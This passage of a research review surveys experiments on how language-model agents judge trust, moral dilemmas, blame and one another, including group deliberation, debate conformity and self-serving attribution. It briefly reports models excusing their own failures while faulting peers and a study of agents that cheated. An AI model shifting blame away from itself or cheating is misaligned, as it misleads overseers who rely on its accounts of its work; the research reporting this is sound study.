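| Values of the two agents | Housing, English | Hobbies, English | Housing, Japanese | Hobbies, Japanese |
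|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 4.52 | 3.70 | 4.15 | 3.87 |
| Closely related | 3.97 | 3.15 | 3.97 | 3.74 |
| Neither related nor opposed | 2.90 | 2.27 | 3.62 | 3.23 |
| Opposed | 2.06 | 1.70 | 3.43 | 3.39 |

Chhogyal and colleagues' formula gives 1 for a shared value, 0 for unrelated values and −1 for conflicting ones. The English results follow the order this formula would predict, but the Japanese results follow it much more weakly. In the Japanese conversations about hobbies, agents with opposed values trusted each other slightly more than agents with unrelated values did. This model's trust therefore depended on the language used, which would not affect a count of shared values.

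Besides similarity, the particular value an agent held also affected its ratings. Agents tended to get higher ratings if their value was benevolence, universalism, tradition, conformity or security, while agents that valued achievement or their own interests had more trouble winning trust. The ratings therefore partly reflect the model's bias toward some values.

It is less clear that the agents were judging values at all. Two agents that both care only about security will agree quickly about a house, and the high rating may reflect an easy conversation. The prompt also asked for an extreme character, and the model may have been reproducing how such characters get on in the human writing it was trained on. Most importantly, the agents only filled in a questionnaire and never had to hand over money or a task. The experiment therefore shows that similar agents rate each other as trustworthy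 in one model, which is now old. It does not show whether they would cooperate more, or whether their trust would be deserved.

### What happens when models discuss a case

The French proposals for collective ethics assume that a group can combine its members' judgments. When the members are language models, their discussion can change those judgments.

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji et al., 2025) compared single models with groups of two or three copies of the same model. It tested GPT-4.1 and five open models: Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. A single model read a moral dilemma and rated, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to break a moral norm for the greater good. In a group, the copies discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree. Each copy then reflected privately and gave a final rating.

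The groups were more accepting of harm in *personal* dilemmas, where the agent harms someone directly, as in the footbridge case. Discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8, by the paper's estimate. Ratings did not change significantly in *impersonal* dilemmas, such as those about flipping a switch. All six models shifted in the same direction overall, and Gemma 3 shifted the most. GPT-4.1 shifted significantly only in groups of three.

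Discussion made the groups more tolerant of the kind of case where the doctrine of double effect is strictest. A judge built from several copies of a model could therefore acquit an agent that a single copy would condemn, even though every copy has the same training and instructions.

Human groups also become more utilitarian when they discuss such dilemmas, which one study cited by Keshmirian and colleagues attributes to greater sensitivity to consequences. No single explanation covered the shift in all the models. On a separate scale of willingness to cause harm as a means to an end, groups scored higher than single models for five of the six models, but not for Qwen3, which had one of the largest shifts on the dilemmas. The main comparison is also between a single rating and one given after six rounds of text, so some of the shift might come from the extra reasoning rather than from discussion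 with other models. The researchers could check this by letting a single model argue with itself for as long.

Averaging can't explain the shift, because if every copy simply moved towards the mean of the group's opinions, the mean would stay where it was. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that, in discussions not specifically about morals, groups from some model families end up outside the range of opinions they started with, which averaging can't produce either.

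Models also vary widely in how much they influence one another. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. They chose posts on which the forum's readers had disagreed most. The models could blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. Each debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds.

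When two models answered at the same time and then read each other's answers, the share of cases in which each changed its first verdict was:

| Debate | First model changed | Second model changed | Never agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 34.1% | 33.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 0.6% | 41.2% | 17.4% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed at first and agreed later in 290 of the 1,000 cases. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six, so almost all of these agreements came from Gemini changing its verdict. This affects who gets blamed, because GPT-4.1 was more lenient at the start. It cleared the poster in 85% of its first answers in one of its two debates and 79% in the other, while Gemini did so in only about half. A panel of the two models would therefore be nearly as lenient as GPT-4.1 alone.

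Speaking order could raise or lower agreement between Claude and GPT-4.1. In the first round, they agreed 66% of the time when neither saw the other's answer. They agreed nearly 90% of the time when Claude answered first and GPT-4.1 read its verdict before replying, but only 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 went first. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimate that each earlier verdict in the same round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of giving that verdict by 9.2 and Gemini's by 5.2, but left Claude's practically unchanged.

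So three matching verdicts from language models may contain little more information than one. Cointe and colleagues suggested pooling agents' judgments into a reputation. A group of language models that wants to do this should collect the judgments before any member has read another's. The agents in Cointe and colleagues' work did not face this problem because each ran its own judgment process.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also used another model to identify the values in each explanation. When two models moved from disagreement to agreement, the overlap in the values they cited grew by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% when they never agreed. This does not establish that one model persuaded the other to adopt its values, because a model that gives in for some other reason will also tend to repeat its opponent's justification. In another experiment, they told the models to emphasise empathy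 and understanding. The models cited that value 20% to 40% more often, but the course of the debates hardly changed, which suggests that the values in an explanation can change considerably with little effect on anything else.

### Their own conduct, a peer's and a person's

Models tend to excuse themselves for failures they would blame another agent for, at least when the cause is unclear. For *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 records of failed tasks that either an agent's own mistake or its circumstances could explain. For example, a program might time out because the agent configured it badly or because the server was slow. Half of the records involved an agent and a human user, and half involved one agent that planned and another that carried out the plan. Each model judged every record twice, as the agent that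 had failed and as an outside auditor, choosing each time between an internal and an external cause.

| Model | With a human user: excuses itself but faults a peer | With a human user: faults the agent both times | With another agent: excuses itself but faults a peer | With another agent: faults the agent both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 94% | 23% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 72% | 23% | 33% |
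| GPT-5-mini | 17% | 79% | 23% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13% | 83% | 31% | 31% |
| QwQ-32B | 18% | 74% | 25% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29% | 51% | 29% | 32% |

The opposite pattern, in which a model faults itself and excuses a peer, occurred in at most 10% of the records for any model, so random changes of mind do not fully explain the differences. The table also suggests that models blame agents more readily than people. GPT-5.1 faulted the agent from both points of view in 94 of 100 records when the other party was a human user, but in only 42 when it was another agent. This evidence is weak because the two sets of records contain different failures. The experiment also concerns competence rather than morality, since a timeout is not a moral wrong.

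Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that ten models were similarly lenient towards an action when the conversation implied that it was their own, but just labelling it as their work had little effect.

Agents can appear to protect their own company when their errors come from their position in a chain of work. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), agents from several companies passed work along a chain and had to say where a defect came from. With six companies, Claude agents located the defect correctly 63.8% of the time when it began in another company and 18.5% when it began in their own. Position explains the gap, because an agent at the point where the defect enters finds it in the material it has just received and blames the previous step. When the researchers removed the company boundaries, accuracy still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7% depending only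 on position, and with position held constant the companies made no difference.

Other tests also found little or no favouritism. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) used a game in which two partners chose how much risk to take for a harvest and then divided the credit or blame. Llama 3.3 agents showed a smaller self-serving bias than people, but they also chose the midpoint of the scale 74% of the time, which left little room for any bias to appear. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) found no sign that GPT-4o favoured its own outputs as a judge, in a small check with 54 samples per model.

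Researchers who rely on model judges now take precautions. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7 read the reasoning of agents that had cheated and recorded whether the agents presented cheating as normal. The judges never saw which model had written a text, and a finding counted only if both judges agreed or a person settled the matter. Hiding the author protects against bias towards a name, though a model might still recognise its own style.

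Models can judge people harshly. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) first had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimate whether a man or a woman on an airline's staff was the pilot. Both models used the fact that most pilots are men. The models then read about a person who learned that a man and a woman had both performed surgery and said the man was more likely to be a doctor. The models rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. GPT-4o's median rating was 2 and Claude's was 1, while people in an earlier study had given medians of 3 to 4. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy because the models condemned a person for reasoning as they had just done.

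The charge is only partly fair. In another experiment, the models almost always estimated that no nurses perform surgery. If that is true, anyone who has performed surgery must be the doctor, whatever their sex, and Person X is mistaken. The low marks for accuracy are therefore consistent with the models' own beliefs. The charge fits the human participants better, because they thought that some nurses do perform surgery. It still applies to the severity of the models' judgments, since Claude always gave the lowest possible mark for fairness and justness.

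A harsh verdict does not always change how a model treats someone. In a related test, Vitali and Banaji let the models divide a small imaginary sum. Claude gave Person X nothing, but gave 15 cents to someone who considered the man and the woman equally likely to be doctors. GPT-4o gave both about the same. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports a similar result in healthcare decisions, where models judged patients' responsibility for harmful behaviour much as people did but would not act on that judgment. Anyone who uses a model's verdicts to predict which partners it will choose should test both the verdicts and the choices.

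None of these experiments shows whether a model judges another model more leniently than it judges a human for the same moral wrong. An experiment could test this by keeping the act the same and changing who did it, as researchers have done with human judges. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party told another to hack bank accounts. When the AI had little freedom of action, people blamed the human more, whether the human gave the order or carried it out. When it had more freedom, they blamed whoever did the hacking. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites two driving studies with opposite results. People blamed the automated driver less than the human in one and more in the other. Nobody appears to have published this kind of comparison with language models as judges. It would be inexpensive to run. A model could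 read the same record of deceptive share orders three times, attributed first to a human trader, then to another company's model and then to a copy of itself.

### Asking for the good and the right separately

A language model usually gives its verdict in one step, without first listing what is good or bad and then applying a principle. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) comes closest to testing separate questions. It asks models what is morally right, what people would do, and what the models themselves would do. The models favoured fairness when judging what was right, but predicted that people would favour loyalty. Their own decisions matched their judgments of what was right. These decisions were hypothetical, however, and OLMo-3 departed from its judgments when it had to act.

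The three questions don't match the French division. An answer about what people would do is a prediction, and an answer about "what is right" still combines values, rules and principles. The study therefore can't show whether a model's verdicts would change if it had to label the options as moral or immoral before choosing one.

An experimenter could test this with the case of the killer at the door. A model would first give its verdict directly. In a fresh conversation, it would only label which moral rules each answer satisfies or breaks, and a short program would then apply a stated ranking of principles to those labels. If the two verdicts differed, the experimenter could look for another ranking that reproduced the direct verdict. A ranking that did so across many cases would be a reasonable estimate of the model's theory of the right. If none did, the labels would be a poor guide to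 how the model judges, even if each one looked sensible.
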